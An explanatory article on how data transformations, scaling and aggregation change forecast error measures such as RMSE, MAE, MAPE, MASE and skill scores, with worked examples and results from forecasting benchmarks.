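Suppose a forecaster takes the logarithm of monthly sales, forecasts the next logarithm, converts the forecast back into units and compares it with actual sales. Only the inputs to the method have changed, so the error is comparable with that of any other method on the same sales. If the forecaster instead compares the forecast logarithm with the actual logarithm, the target has changed too, and the error is not comparable with errors measured in units.

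Adjusting the input data can make forecasts much better or worse. Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested 11 methods on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition. They ran each method on 16 versions of the data, one for each combination of four reversible adjustments, and converted the forecasts back to the original scale. Choosing the best combination for each series brought gains of about 27% to 87%, depending on the method. If those combinations were chosen using the test errors, a forecaster who has to choose in advance would gain less.

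Some methods adjust the data internally, as ARIMA does when it replaces a series with its changes. When the researchers did not adjust the data themselves, these methods had lower errors than all the others. Linear regression improved substantially when the researchers gave it changes instead of levels. Hewamalage and colleagues similarly object to claims that ARIMA can handle trending data and machine learning cannot, because a forecaster can convert a series to changes before using any method.

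The next table covers the other case, in which the forecaster applies the same adjustment to the forecasts and the actual values before scoring.

| Adjustment | RMSE and MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a seasonal effect | Unchanged | Changes with the level |
| Dividing by a seasonal factor or price index | Each error changes by that factor | Unchanged |
| Taking logarithms | Become approximate relative errors | Loses its meaning |
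| Taking differences, one step ahead | Unchanged | Usually much higher |
| Standardising | Divided by the standard deviation | Loses its meaning |

### Seasonal adjustment and inflation

Suppose December sales are usually 50 units above average, and the forecast is 140 units but actual sales are 150. Subtracting those 50 units from both numbers leaves the error at 10 units but raises the percentage error from 6.7% to 10%. If December sales are instead usually 1.5 times the average, the forecaster divides both numbers by 1.5. The error falls to 6.7 units, and the percentage error stays at 6.7%.

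Seasonal adjustment also removes the need to forecast the seasonal pattern. Suppose a series has a seasonal pattern with a standard deviation of 20 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. On the original data, a method that always forecasts the true average has an RMSE of 22.4, while a method that also includes the exact seasonal pattern has an RMSE of 10. On seasonally adjusted data, both have an RMSE of 10.

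To adjust for inflation, a forecaster divides each value by a price index. RMSE and MAE then depend on the base year. If prices doubled between 2000 and 2025, an RMSE of 12 million dollars in 2025 prices is 6 million in 2000 prices. MAPE is the same in either year's prices. The adjustment also gives errors from years with high prices less weight in RMSE and MAE.

These comparisons use the actual price index to convert the forecasts, but a forecaster who predicts revenue in current prices also has to predict inflation. If typical errors are 4% for sales volume and 3% for prices, and the two are independent, the typical error for revenue is about 5%, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. Revenue can be easier to forecast than volume if the two errors tend to offset each other, as when unexpectedly high prices reduce sales.

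### Logarithms

The error on a logarithmic scale is the logarithm of a ratio:

ln y − ln ŷ = ln(y / ŷ)

On a natural log scale, a forecast of 110 for an actual value of 100 has an error of −0.095, and so does a forecast of 1,100 for an actual value of 1,000. RMSE and MAE calculated on this scale therefore don't depend on the units of the data, but they do depend on the base of the logarithm. With base 10, both errors are −0.041.

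MAPE makes little sense on a logarithmic scale, because there it depends on the units of the data. Taking natural logarithms reduces the percentage error of the first forecast from 10% to 2.1%, because the actual value of 100 becomes 4.61. If the forecaster records the data in thousands, the error becomes 4.1%, because the actual value is then 0.1 and its logarithm is −2.30.

If sales are lognormal, converting the mean of their logarithms back to the original units gives the median of sales. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the median is 12% below the mean, so a forecaster scored by RMSE needs to raise the converted forecast.

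Converting forecasts back from a logarithmic scale also magnifies large errors. An error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale is about 10% in the original units, but an error of 3 means a forecast about 20 times too high or too low. Galindo Padilha and colleagues found that errors became very large for several methods when they combined ordinary and seasonal differencing with the Box-Cox transformation, a family of power transformations that includes the logarithm. They attribute this to unnecessary differencing, which made forecasts erratic on some series, and to reversing the transformation, which then amplified the errors.

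### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. For one-step-ahead forecasts, this leaves RMSE and MAE unchanged, because the forecaster already knows the latest level. If sales rise from 990 to 1,000 and the forecast was 998, the error is 2 whether the target is the level or the change. The percentage error is 0.2% for the level but 20% for the change of 10. If sales do not change, the percentage error of the change is undefined.

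Over longer horizons, the errors in the changes accumulate. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the first and second changes, the error in the level after two steps is e₁ + e₂, and its square is:

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

The last term is negative when the two errors tend to have opposite signs and positive when they tend to have the same sign. It can reverse the ranking of two methods, as in this example with forecasts from many origins.

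| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average e₁² | 9 | 4 |
| Average e₂² | 9 | 4 |
| Average e₁e₂ | −6 | 3 |
| MSE of the changes | 9 | 4 |
| MSE of the level after one step | 9 | 4 |
| MSE of the level after two steps | 6 | 14 |
| MSE of the levels, both steps | 7.5 | 9 |

Method B is better at forecasting the changes, but method A is better at forecasting the levels on average.

Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that such reversals are a general weakness of MSE. A linear model can describe the same process in levels or in differences, but one method may have the lowest MSE in levels and another in differences. A third may have the lowest MSE for combinations of series that move together in the long run, and a fourth for other combinations of variables. Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System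 Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, specify that the problem arises in forecasts more than one step ahead.

Clements and Hendry proposed another measure, the generalised forecast error second moment (GFESM), which also takes account of how errors at different horizons are related. Write a and b for the averages of e₁² and e₂², and c for the average of e₁e₂. For one series and two steps, GFESM is ab − c². Calculating it from the errors in levels gives the same result:

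a(a + b + 2c) − (a + c)² = ab − c²

In the example, it is 45 for method A and 7 for method B, so method B wins in both forms.

Hendry and Martinez report criticism that GFESM puts too much weight on one-step errors. If the forecaster knows the model's true parameters and the error variance is constant, those errors alone determine the ranking at every horizon. GFESM estimates also become zero when the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of forecast origins. One earlier study needed at least 80 origins and had as few as 28, so it had to assume that the errors of different variables were unrelated. *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* says that an unchanging ranking is only one of several properties a measure should have, and that the simulation supporting GFESM had no obvious connection to real data.

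Hungnes warns in *Equal predictability test for multi-step-ahead system forecasts invariant to linear transformations* that conclusions can depend on whether forecasters report levels or differences, or log-levels or growth rates. The paper presents a significance test that avoids this problem and applies it to forecasts by Statistics Norway and Norway's central bank. When only one form matters to the user, scoring that form is simpler. For example, a company planning its warehouse space needs the level of its stock, while a trader may need only the change in a price.

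### Smoothing, outliers and zeros

Smoothing makes the target less variable. Suppose monthly sales fluctuate independently around a known average with a standard deviation of 10. The best forecast of next month's sales has an RMSE of 10. If the target is instead the average of next month and the two months before it, the forecaster already knows two of the three values, and the RMSE falls to 3.3 even though the forecaster is no better at predicting next month. MAE falls by the same proportion, and MAPE by roughly the same proportion if the fluctuations are small compared with average sales.

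Removing outliers from the training set can improve forecasts, but removing them from the test set removes errors from the score. If a method misses by 5 units in 11 months and by 100 in the twelfth, its RMSE is 29.3 and its MAE is 12.9. Without the twelfth month, both are 5. Excluding that month is reasonable if a faulty sensor produced the value, but not if sales really surged and the company had to meet the demand.

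A forecasting method may deliberately ignore isolated spikes. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* that this increases MSE and MAE on the original data, even if the forecast follows the underlying pattern better.

Leaving out zeros changes which forecast is best. Suppose a product sells 0, 0, 0 and 8 units in four weeks.

| Forecast every week | MAE, all weeks | RMSE, all weeks | MAE, RMSE without zeros | MAPE without zeros |
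|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6 | 75% |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 0 | 0% |

A forecast of 8 looks perfect when the zeros are missing, but a shop that followed it would order 32 units and sell 8.

### Revised official data

Statistical agencies often revise their first estimates of quantities such as economic growth, sometimes years later. A forecast of 2.0% growth is 0.5 points too high if the first estimate is 1.5%, but 0.3 points too low if the final figure is 2.3%. The revision reduces the forecast's percentage error from 33% to 13%.

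Revisions to the data can increase or reduce the average error. Suppose forecasts have an RMSE of 0.6 points against the final figures, and the first estimates contain independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. The RMSE against the first estimates is then √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, so the revisions reduce it to 0.6. If the revisions instead add information that nobody could have predicted, the final figures can be harder to forecast than the first estimates.

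Two studies of the same forecasts can report different errors if they use different releases of the data. A study should also produce each forecast using only the figures available at the forecast origin, since later revisions would leak information from after that date.

### Standardisation

Standardising a series means subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s. The mean cancels out of the error:

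(y − m)/s − (ŷ − m)/s = (y − ŷ)/s

RMSE and MAE are therefore divided by s, and MSE by s². The same RMSE of 12 units can look very different after standardisation.

| Standard deviation of the series | RMSE | Standardised RMSE | Standardised MSE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

MAPE is no longer useful, because a standardised series has an average of zero and usually includes negative values.

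The standard deviation can also depend on the length of the series. If a series rises steadily by b units per month for n months, its standard deviation is about bn/√12. With a rise of 1 unit per month, this is 35 over 120 months and 69 over 240 months. Dividing an RMSE of 12 by these gives standardised values of 0.35 and 0.17. Doubling the length halves the standardised RMSE and divides the standardised MSE by four, although the forecasts miss by the same number of units.

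Doubling the length of a random walk typically increases its standard deviation by about 40%. If a series fluctuates around a constant level, doubling its length makes little difference to the standard deviation once the series is long enough to estimate it well.

### Standardised errors in benchmark studies

Many machine-learning studies report MSE and MAE only on standardised data. *LagNet* (2026), which tests a method for long-range forecasting on eight public datasets, standardises each variable with the mean and standard deviation of its training set. This prevents leakage, but it means the errors are divided by a standard deviation that depends on how the data are split. The training set is 60% of some datasets and 70% of the others. For a series with a steady linear trend, moving from 60% to 70% would lower the standardised MSE of the same forecasts by about 27%.

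Differences between methods are often much smaller than that. In an illustrative benchmark table, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto list three methods from 2025 with MSEs of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset. A standard deviation 1% larger would reduce an MSE of 0.312 to 0.306.

Standardised errors can also seem low when percentage errors are high. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) reports the following results on ETTh1, a dataset of sensor readings from an electricity transformer.

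| Method | Standardised MAE | Original MAE | WAPE | MAPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PatchTST | 0.426 | 1.60 | 34% | 64% |
| Crossformer | 0.456 | 1.83 | 39% | 65% |
| FEDformer | 0.460 | 1.71 | 37% | 69% |
| Autoformer | 0.483 | 1.74 | 38% | 70% |

Crossformer has the second-lowest MAE on standardised data but the highest in the original units, probably because the dataset contains several variables with different standard deviations, so standardisation changes their weights in the average. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) divides every error on a dataset by the same constant, which leaves the relative differences between methods unchanged.

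*Dualformer* (2026) notes that its errors appear larger after conversion to the original scale. The conversion multiplies each error by the standard deviation, so the larger errors don't mean the forecasts are worse. *IN-Flow* (2024) uses original data throughout its experiments but multiplies the published MSEs by 0.1 for ETTh1 and by 0.0001 for a weather dataset to make them easier to read. A reader who missed this could think the forecasts were far more accurate than they are.

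Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BITS*, say that studies of irregularly spaced time series normalise the same dataset in different ways, which makes their MSEs hard to compare. Their benchmark normalises the data in the same way for all methods and scores them on both normalised and original data. The default is min-max normalisation, which subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. If a series runs from 0 to 200 and has a standard deviation of 40, an RMSE of 12 becomes 0.06 under min-max normalisation but 0.30 under standardisation. The MSEs are 0.0036 and 0.09, a 25-fold difference.

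### Mean output, peak output or capacity

Energy forecasters often divide RMSE by a typical or maximum output. Suppose a wind farm can produce up to 100 megawatts (MW), but its highest output during the test is 90 MW and its average is 30 MW. If the RMSE is 9 MW, the normalised error depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Normalised RMSE |
|---|---:|
| Installed capacity, 100 MW | 9% |
| Peak output, 90 MW | 10% |
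| Mean output, 30 MW | 30% |

Peak output depends on the test period, and a single extreme value can change it. *Vertical Power Flow Forecast with LSTMs Using Regular Training Update Strategies* (2020) therefore replaces the maximum and minimum with values slightly inside the extremes. Capacity is more stable, but dividing errors by it makes them look small at a site that usually runs far below capacity.

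Dividing RMSE by the mean can produce huge values when the mean is close to zero. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) divides RMSE by the mean absolute value in tests on 54 energy datasets. For Chronos-2, a pre-trained model that also received information such as weather forecasts, the median result was 0.038 for regional and industrial electricity demand and 0.79 for household demand. For the services that keep a power grid in balance, the median was 2.45, but a tenth of the results were above 48 million. Those services are sometimes almost inactive, which makes the denominator tiny.

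### Totals and individual series

When a forecaster adds series together, some of their errors cancel out. If N series have errors with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between any two of them, the error in the total has a standard deviation of:

σ√[N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)]

Suppose a company forecasts sales to 100 customers who each buy 50 units a month on average.

| | One customer | Total, independent errors | Total, correlation of 0.2 |
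|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean sales | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| RMSE | 20 | 200 | 912 |
| RMSE divided by mean sales | 40% | 4% | 18% |

Combining customers raises the RMSE of the total in units but lowers it as a percentage. If the errors are correlated, for example because a recession affects every customer, adding more customers lowers the percentage only to a limit. With a correlation of 0.2, it cannot fall below about 18%. Obermeier and colleagues found that normalised errors fell consistently as they combined more households, companies or electric car charging stations.

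Aggregating the data can also change which method is best. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) studied monthly spending by 1,887 business customers of their employer, an online marketplace for technical services. The company's baseline method, a seasonal naive forecast adjusted for recent growth, ranked 2nd of 19 on the market total, and no other method was significantly better. On individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

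The two rankings used different sets of methods, forecast origins and error measures. When Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight origins, the baseline still ranked 2nd on the total but 17th on individual customers. Changing the error measure for the total moved the baseline to 1st. Giving larger customers more weight in the full comparison raised it only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

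They attribute the reversal to how variable the series are. In a typical month, the market total moved by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moved by 32%. Almost any method can forecast the smooth total, so the differences between methods appear on the irregular series. When they divided all customers into five groups by size and forecast each group's total, the baseline had already fallen to 14th of 19.

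No method was significantly better on the total, but this is weaker evidence than the ranks suggest, because the test used only 126 forecast errors, compared with 66,068 for individual customers, and could have missed real differences.

Islam and Mohammed found the same pattern in public sales data from ten Walmart stores. A similar baseline ranked 1st of 7 methods on total sales but last on the roughly 30,000 series for each product in each store, where all six other methods were significantly better. After they added five pre-trained models, the baseline ranked 2nd of 12 on total sales and was still last on the individual series.

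The effect was weaker on 304 Australian tourism series, which are already fairly smooth. The baseline again fell from first to last of the seven methods, but only one of the other six was significantly better on the individual series.

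## Errors measured against a naive forecast

A forecasting method with no skill can still have a very low percentage error. Suppose a share's daily price changes are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.25%. The naive forecast, which repeats the latest price, then misses by about 0.80 standard deviations on average, so its MAPE is about 1%. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Forecasting* notes that share prices behave much like a random walk over short periods. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's price with a MAPE of 1% may therefore have learned nothing about price changes. A MAPE of 20% would be a much better result on a series where the naive forecast has a MAPE of 40%.

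A forecaster can compare a method with a naive forecast by dividing the method's error by the naive forecast's error. Relative MAE and the skill score use errors from the test set for both, while MASE and RMSSE use the naive forecast's error from the training set.

### Definitions

The first two measures compare a method with a reference forecast, usually the naive or seasonal naive forecast, on the same test data:

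Relative MAE = test MAE of the method / test MAE of the reference

Skill score = 1 − relative MAE

A skill score of 20% means the method's MAE is 20% below the reference's. A score of zero means the two are equally accurate, and a negative score means the method is worse. Many studies calculate the skill score from MSE instead, which makes the same improvement look larger. If a method's RMSE is 20% below the reference's, its skill score from MSE is 36%, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

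The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the test MAE by the average one-step change in the training set, which is the in-sample MAE of the naive forecast. With n training values, the formula is:

MASE = test MAE / [(|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)]

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squared errors in the same way:

RMSSE = test RMSE / √{[(y₂ − y₁)² + (y₃ − y₂)² + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁)²] / (n − 1)}

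For seasonal data, forecasters usually replace each one-step change with the change since the same season one cycle earlier.

Suppose the training values are 100, 104, 98, 102 and 110, and the test values are 113, 107, 111 and 117. The one-step naive forecast has an MAE of 5.5 on the training set and 4.75 on the test set. A method with absolute errors of 2, 4, 3 and 5 on the test set has an MAE of 3.5.

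| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Relative MAE | 3.5 / 4.75 | 0.74 |
| Skill score from MAE | 1 − 0.74 | 26% |
| Skill score from MSE | 1 − 13.5 / 24.25 | 44% |
| MASE | 3.5 / 5.5 | 0.64 |
| RMSSE | 3.67 / 5.74 | 0.64 |

These results stay the same if the forecaster converts the data to other units or adds a constant to every value, so a temperature forecast has the same MASE in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin. The denominator is fixed for any one series, so the best forecast is still the median under MASE and the mean under RMSSE.

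Studies define MASE differently. The formula in *Forecasting solar power output in Ibadan* (2025) does not separate training data from test data, so readers cannot tell from the formula which period the denominator covers.

### The case for MASE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* after showing how easily other measures fail. Percentage errors fail on two of their three example series because those series contain zeros. The third series, from the M3-Competition, has equal consecutive values, so the naive forecast's error is sometimes zero. Measures that divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period are then infinite, or undefined if the method's error is also zero. MASE was the only measure in their comparison that they could use on these series, because its denominator is zero only if every training value is the same.

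Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period is unreliable even when none of the naive errors is exactly zero. If the two errors are independent and normal with mean zero, their ratio has a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so common in this distribution that it has no mean, so the average ratio does not converge as the test gets longer.

Relative MAE avoids most of this by averaging the errors before dividing, but it needs several forecasts of the same series. A test from a single origin gives only one error at each horizon. MASE can still be calculated from that one error because its denominator comes from the training set. Hyndman and Koehler used this property to plot the average MASE of four methods at each horizon on the M3 data.

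*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) supports MASE with an argument about significance tests. The Diebold-Mariano test divides the average difference between two methods' losses by its standard error. For equally accurate methods, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, but only if the losses have a finite mean and variance. Scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because they are all divided by the same number.

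To check this, Franses simulated a series that depends equally on two predictors and gave each of two models only one of them, so that neither had an advantage. The test compared 1,000 forecasts from each model, and Franses repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The test results were close to normally distributed for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but far from it for percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors divided by the naive forecast's error.

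This is stronger evidence against the other measures than for MASE in particular. On a single series, the divisor cancels out of the test, so MASE and MAE give the same result. The simulated series also had a mean of zero, which is the worst case for percentage errors.

### Averaging ratios over many series

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to how MASE combines series. They show that the MASE of a whole dataset is a weighted arithmetic mean of the ratio of each series' test MAE to its naive MAE, with weights equal to the number of forecasts. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, which suggests that the naive forecast is better.

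If the two forecasts swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the average is again 1.25, so each forecast appears 25% worse than the other. Davydenko and Fildes therefore recommend the geometric mean of the relative MAEs, which here is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever forecast is the reference. In *Forecast Error Measures* (2016), they specify that both MAEs should come from the test period.

Whether the arithmetic mean is biased depends on what the user wants to average. MASE measures error in multiples of each series' typical naive error. In the example, the method's MASE is lower than the naive forecast's by 0.5 on the first series and higher by 1 on the second, so its total error is larger on that scale. The geometric mean treats halving an error and doubling it as equally important. Neither average measures error in the data's original units. If the naive forecast's MAE is 10 units on the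 first series and 100 on the second, the method reduces the first by 5 and increases the second by 100.

Their other objection is that a few series with tiny denominators can dominate the average. Suppose a product sold only one unit in 24 training months, and not in the first or last month. The average absolute monthly change is 2/23, or about 0.09, so a test error of 5 units gives a MASE of 57.5. Davydenko and Fildes found such outliers mainly in short series.

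The test data covered 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Software produced monthly forecasts one step ahead, and the company's experts changed 4,779 of them. The table shows the errors for all 4,779, and separately for the 3,394 that the experts raised.

| Measure | All changes: before | All changes: after | Raised forecasts: before | Raised forecasts: after |
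|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% | 38.9% | 61.5% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% | 25.5% | 20.7% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of relative MAEs | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

According to MAPE, the experts made the forecasts worse. The other three measures show an improvement when all the changes are taken together. MASE fell by about 6% and the geometric mean by 10%, and these two results are much closer to each other than either is to the MAPE result. They lead to different conclusions only when experts raised the forecasts, where one measure shows a slight improvement and the other shows none.

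The geometric mean fails if either forecast is perfect on any series, because an MAE of zero makes the product zero or undefined. It can also mislead when each series has very few test errors. Davydenko and Fildes give an example with one error per series, in which two methods have the same RMSE but one makes more extreme errors. Most of that method's errors are small, so the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.69 in its favour. Davydenko and Fildes found that the problem becomes negligible with about five errors per series.

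### A MASE of 1 at different horizons

Because scaled measures have no units, researchers often compare them across datasets. *NeuralProphet* (2021), which presents a forecasting tool, recommends MASE and RMSSE partly for this reason. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) states the common rule that a method with a MASE above 1 is worse than the naive forecast.

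That rule can be wrong even one step ahead. In the earlier example, the naive forecast itself has a MASE of 4.75/5.5, or 0.86, because the test period was calmer than the training period. A method with a MASE of 0.9 would be worse than the naive forecast, although its MASE is below 1. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) more carefully interprets MASE as a comparison with the naive forecast's average error on the training data. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) likewise explains that the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE compares its test-period errors with its past errors.

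The discrepancy grows with the forecast horizon. On a random walk whose steps are normal with standard deviation σ, the naive forecast is the best possible, and its average absolute error at horizon h is 0.80σ√h. The denominator of MASE is the average one-step naive error in the training set, which is close to 0.80σ when the training set is long. The naive forecast's expected MASE at horizon h is therefore about √h.

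| Horizons in the average | MASE of the best forecast | RMSSE of the best forecast | Relative MAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1 to 12 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 24 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1 |

A study that forecasts one month ahead could therefore report a MASE of 1.0, and one that forecasts a year ahead a MASE of 2.4, even if both used the available information perfectly. For this reason, Hewamalage and colleagues warn that MASE is not comparable between datasets with different horizons.

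The effect is smaller when a series returns to a constant mean, but still large enough to mislead. If each deviation from the mean is 0.7 times the previous one plus a normal random step, the naive forecast has an expected MASE of about 1.62 over horizons 1 to 12. The best possible forecast is clearly better, but its expected MASE of about 1.23 is still above 1.

The denominator also depends on the seasonal cycle the forecaster assumes. On a random walk, the average change over 12 steps is √12, or about 3.5, times the average one-step change. Treating the series as monthly data with a yearly cycle therefore lowers the MASE of the best forecast over a year from 2.4 to 0.7. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn in *fev-bench* that changes in pandas, a widely used data library, can alter the detected frequency of a series, and with it the cycle length and the MASE. This can affect their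 benchmark because its software deliberately does not fix the pandas version.

### Unstable denominators

The denominator of MASE is an estimate, and a short training set makes it imprecise. With 24 monthly observations and a yearly cycle, it averages only 12 seasonal changes. For a simulated seasonal ARIMA process, Ebrahim and El-Kotory report that the denominator's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 0.33 with 24 observations and 0.09 with 200.

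Suppose the MASE denominator averages 10 and a method's test MAE is also 10. The table shows the MASE when the denominator is one standard deviation below or above its average.

| Training observations | Low denominator | MASE | High denominator | MASE |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 6.7 | 1.49 | 13.3 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 1.10 | 10.9 | 0.92 |

With 24 observations, chance variation in the denominator can double a forecast's MASE without any change in its accuracy. This variation also raises the average MASE, because a denominator that is too low increases MASE by more than one that is too high by the same amount reduces it. If the denominator varies independently of the test errors, a coefficient of variation of 0.33 raises the average MASE by roughly 11%, and one of 0.09 raises it by less than 1%.

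A longer series does not always solve the problem. On a seasonal exponential smoothing process, the coefficient of variation stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length Ebrahim and El-Kotory tried. They therefore consider the MASE levels imprecise in these cases but trust comparisons between methods on the same series, because the methods share a denominator.

A lasting change in volatility also shifts MASE. If the steps of a random walk are twice as large in the test period as in the training period, the one-step naive forecast has a MASE of about 2, while its relative MAE is still 1. But relative MAE needs enough test data, since a short test period can include an unusually good or bad run for the reference forecast.

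### Weak reference forecasts

A method can look skilful because the reference forecast suits the series badly. Suppose sales fluctuate independently around a constant level. The naive forecast's errors are then √2 times as large as those of a forecast that always gives the average. The constant forecast therefore has a skill score of 29% based on MAE, or 50% based on MSE, even though nothing beyond the average can be predicted.

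The seasonal naive forecast is a poor reference for a random walk. With a 12-month cycle, it uses the value from 12 months before the month it forecasts, so its average error is 3.5 times the average one-step change. Measured against it, the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value, has a skill score of 71% one step ahead and 30% over horizons 1 to 12. A more complex method that also scored 30% over those horizons would be no more accurate than the plain naive forecast.

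A weak reference also makes the value 1 harder to interpret on real data. In Islam and Mohammed's study of 1,887 business customers, the plain seasonal naive forecast ranked 24th of 25 methods, with an average MASE of 1.24 and an average RMSSE of 1.10. They describe a score below 1 as beating this forecast, but the forecast's own scores would be exactly 1 if the denominator came from the same test periods. Eleven other methods beat the seasonal naive forecast on MASE while still scoring above 1.

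### A scaling mistake that reversed a result

Islam and Mohammed also report an error in their own first analysis. For each customer, their company ranks the candidate methods on past data and averages the forecasts of the best three that pass its checks. They tested whether this rule was better than always using the company's baseline method, and in the first results it was substantially worse.

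The RMSE of the combined forecasts was originally divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE instead of its RMSE. The smaller divisor inflated the rule's error scores, while the individual methods' scores used the correct divisor. After the correction, the rule had an average RMSSE of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the baseline, and it won in 77% of 5,832 tests.

The reversal required quite uneven errors. If the seasonal naive forecast's errors had been normally distributed, its RMSE would have been about 1.25 times its MAE, and the mistake would have raised the rule's score only to about 0.91. These irregular series must typically have had a higher ratio. Islam and Mohammed point out that the wrong result did not look absurd, and that such mistakes are easy to make when a study scores a combination of methods alongside single ones.

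### Skill scores in large benchmarks

The fev-bench benchmark contains 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets. For each task, Shchur and colleagues divide a method's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, take the geometric mean over all tasks and subtract it from 1:

Skill score = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀₀)^(1/100)

Dividing one forecast's MASE by another's removes much of the dependence on the training data. For one series and one origin, the training-set denominator cancels, leaving the relative MAE. When a task contains many series, the denominators still determine each series's weight.

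| Method | Skill score from MASE | Skill score from quantile loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 42.2% |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 42.6% |
| Combination of statistical methods | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% |

The first three are pre-trained models. The last column uses a measure that scores forecasts of nine points of the probability distribution instead of a single value. Scores are higher in that column because the seasonal naive forecast is further behind the models on that measure, not because the models forecast distributions more accurately than single values.

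A geometric mean has the advantage that changing the reference forecast changes every score but not the ranking, as long as no ratio reaches the limits. Readers can also compare two methods without the reference by dividing one score by the other. Chronos-2's typical error is 64.5% of the seasonal naive forecast's and TimesFM-2.5's is 69.8%, so Chronos-2's is about 8% lower than TimesFM-2.5's.

Some of the scores include results from other methods. When a method fails on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the seasonal naive forecast's error, which counts as no skill. They did this for the statistical combination on four tasks. If a pre-trained model's developers report that its training data overlap with a task, they give the model the score of an older one, Chronos-Bolt, on that task. This applies to 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0.

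The TIME benchmark combines results from its 98 tasks in a similar way, but Qiao and colleagues report the geometric mean itself, so lower values are better. They also calculate a ratio for each variable and group the variables by their patterns. Most models had larger gains over the seasonal naive forecast on variables with strong trends and on non-stationary variables. At least part of that gain arises because the seasonal naive forecast copies old values and cannot follow a change in level.

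The rankings also changed with the grouping. The model Toto ranked third on non-stationary variables and sixth on stationary ones, and the rankings by variable did not match the overall ranking by task. Qiao and colleagues consider it an open question which level of averaging is best. They also show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that has a MASE of only 0.66 but misses the sharp spikes in the series, which could be what a user most needs to predict.

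## Comparing errors across published studies

Benchmarks such as TIME and fev-bench score every method on the same tasks. Most published studies differ in their data, horizons and test periods, so a lower error in one study may have little to do with its method. In a few fields, researchers have collected hundreds of published errors and used regression to estimate how much these differences affect the error.

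### Errors from solar power papers

Nguyen and Müsgens (2021), in *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?*, reviewed 180 papers on forecasting the output of photovoltaic (PV) panels but could use only 66. They dropped papers that did not clearly state the horizon, time step, test set or error formula, and excluded daily totals and forecasts more than two days ahead. The remaining papers gave 1,136 error values, each the average error of one model.

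The papers used RMSE, MAE and MAPE with three kinds of scaling, which makes nine measures. Two of the nine are the same quantity under different names. One is MAE divided by the plant's capacity, and the other is a "MAPE" that divides each error by capacity instead of actual output.

The formulas can also be applied with or without the hours of darkness, when both output and forecast are zero. If half of all hours are dark, including them halves MAE and reduces RMSE by 29%. Average output also halves, so if the errors are divided by it, including the dark hours leaves the scaled MAE unchanged but raises the scaled RMSE by 41%.

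Nguyen and Müsgens pool all nine measures in their main regression, so an RMSE of 10% of capacity and a MAPE of 10% count as the same result. The regression estimates how the error changes with test length, forecast horizon, model type, publication year and the number of data-processing techniques. They ran it on all the values and then only on tests of at least a year.

| | All tests | Tests of at least a year |
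|---|---:|---:|
| Error values | 1,136 | 389 |
| Change in error per extra test day | +0.009 points | +0.010 points |
| Day-ahead forecasts, compared with up to an hour ahead | +0.4 points | +6.1 points |
| Hybrid models, compared with classical statistical models | −2.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Adjusted R² | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Residual standard error | 9.0 points | 5.8 points |

Hybrid models combine physical and statistical methods. Over a year, 0.009 points a day adds up to about 3.3 percentage points of extra error.

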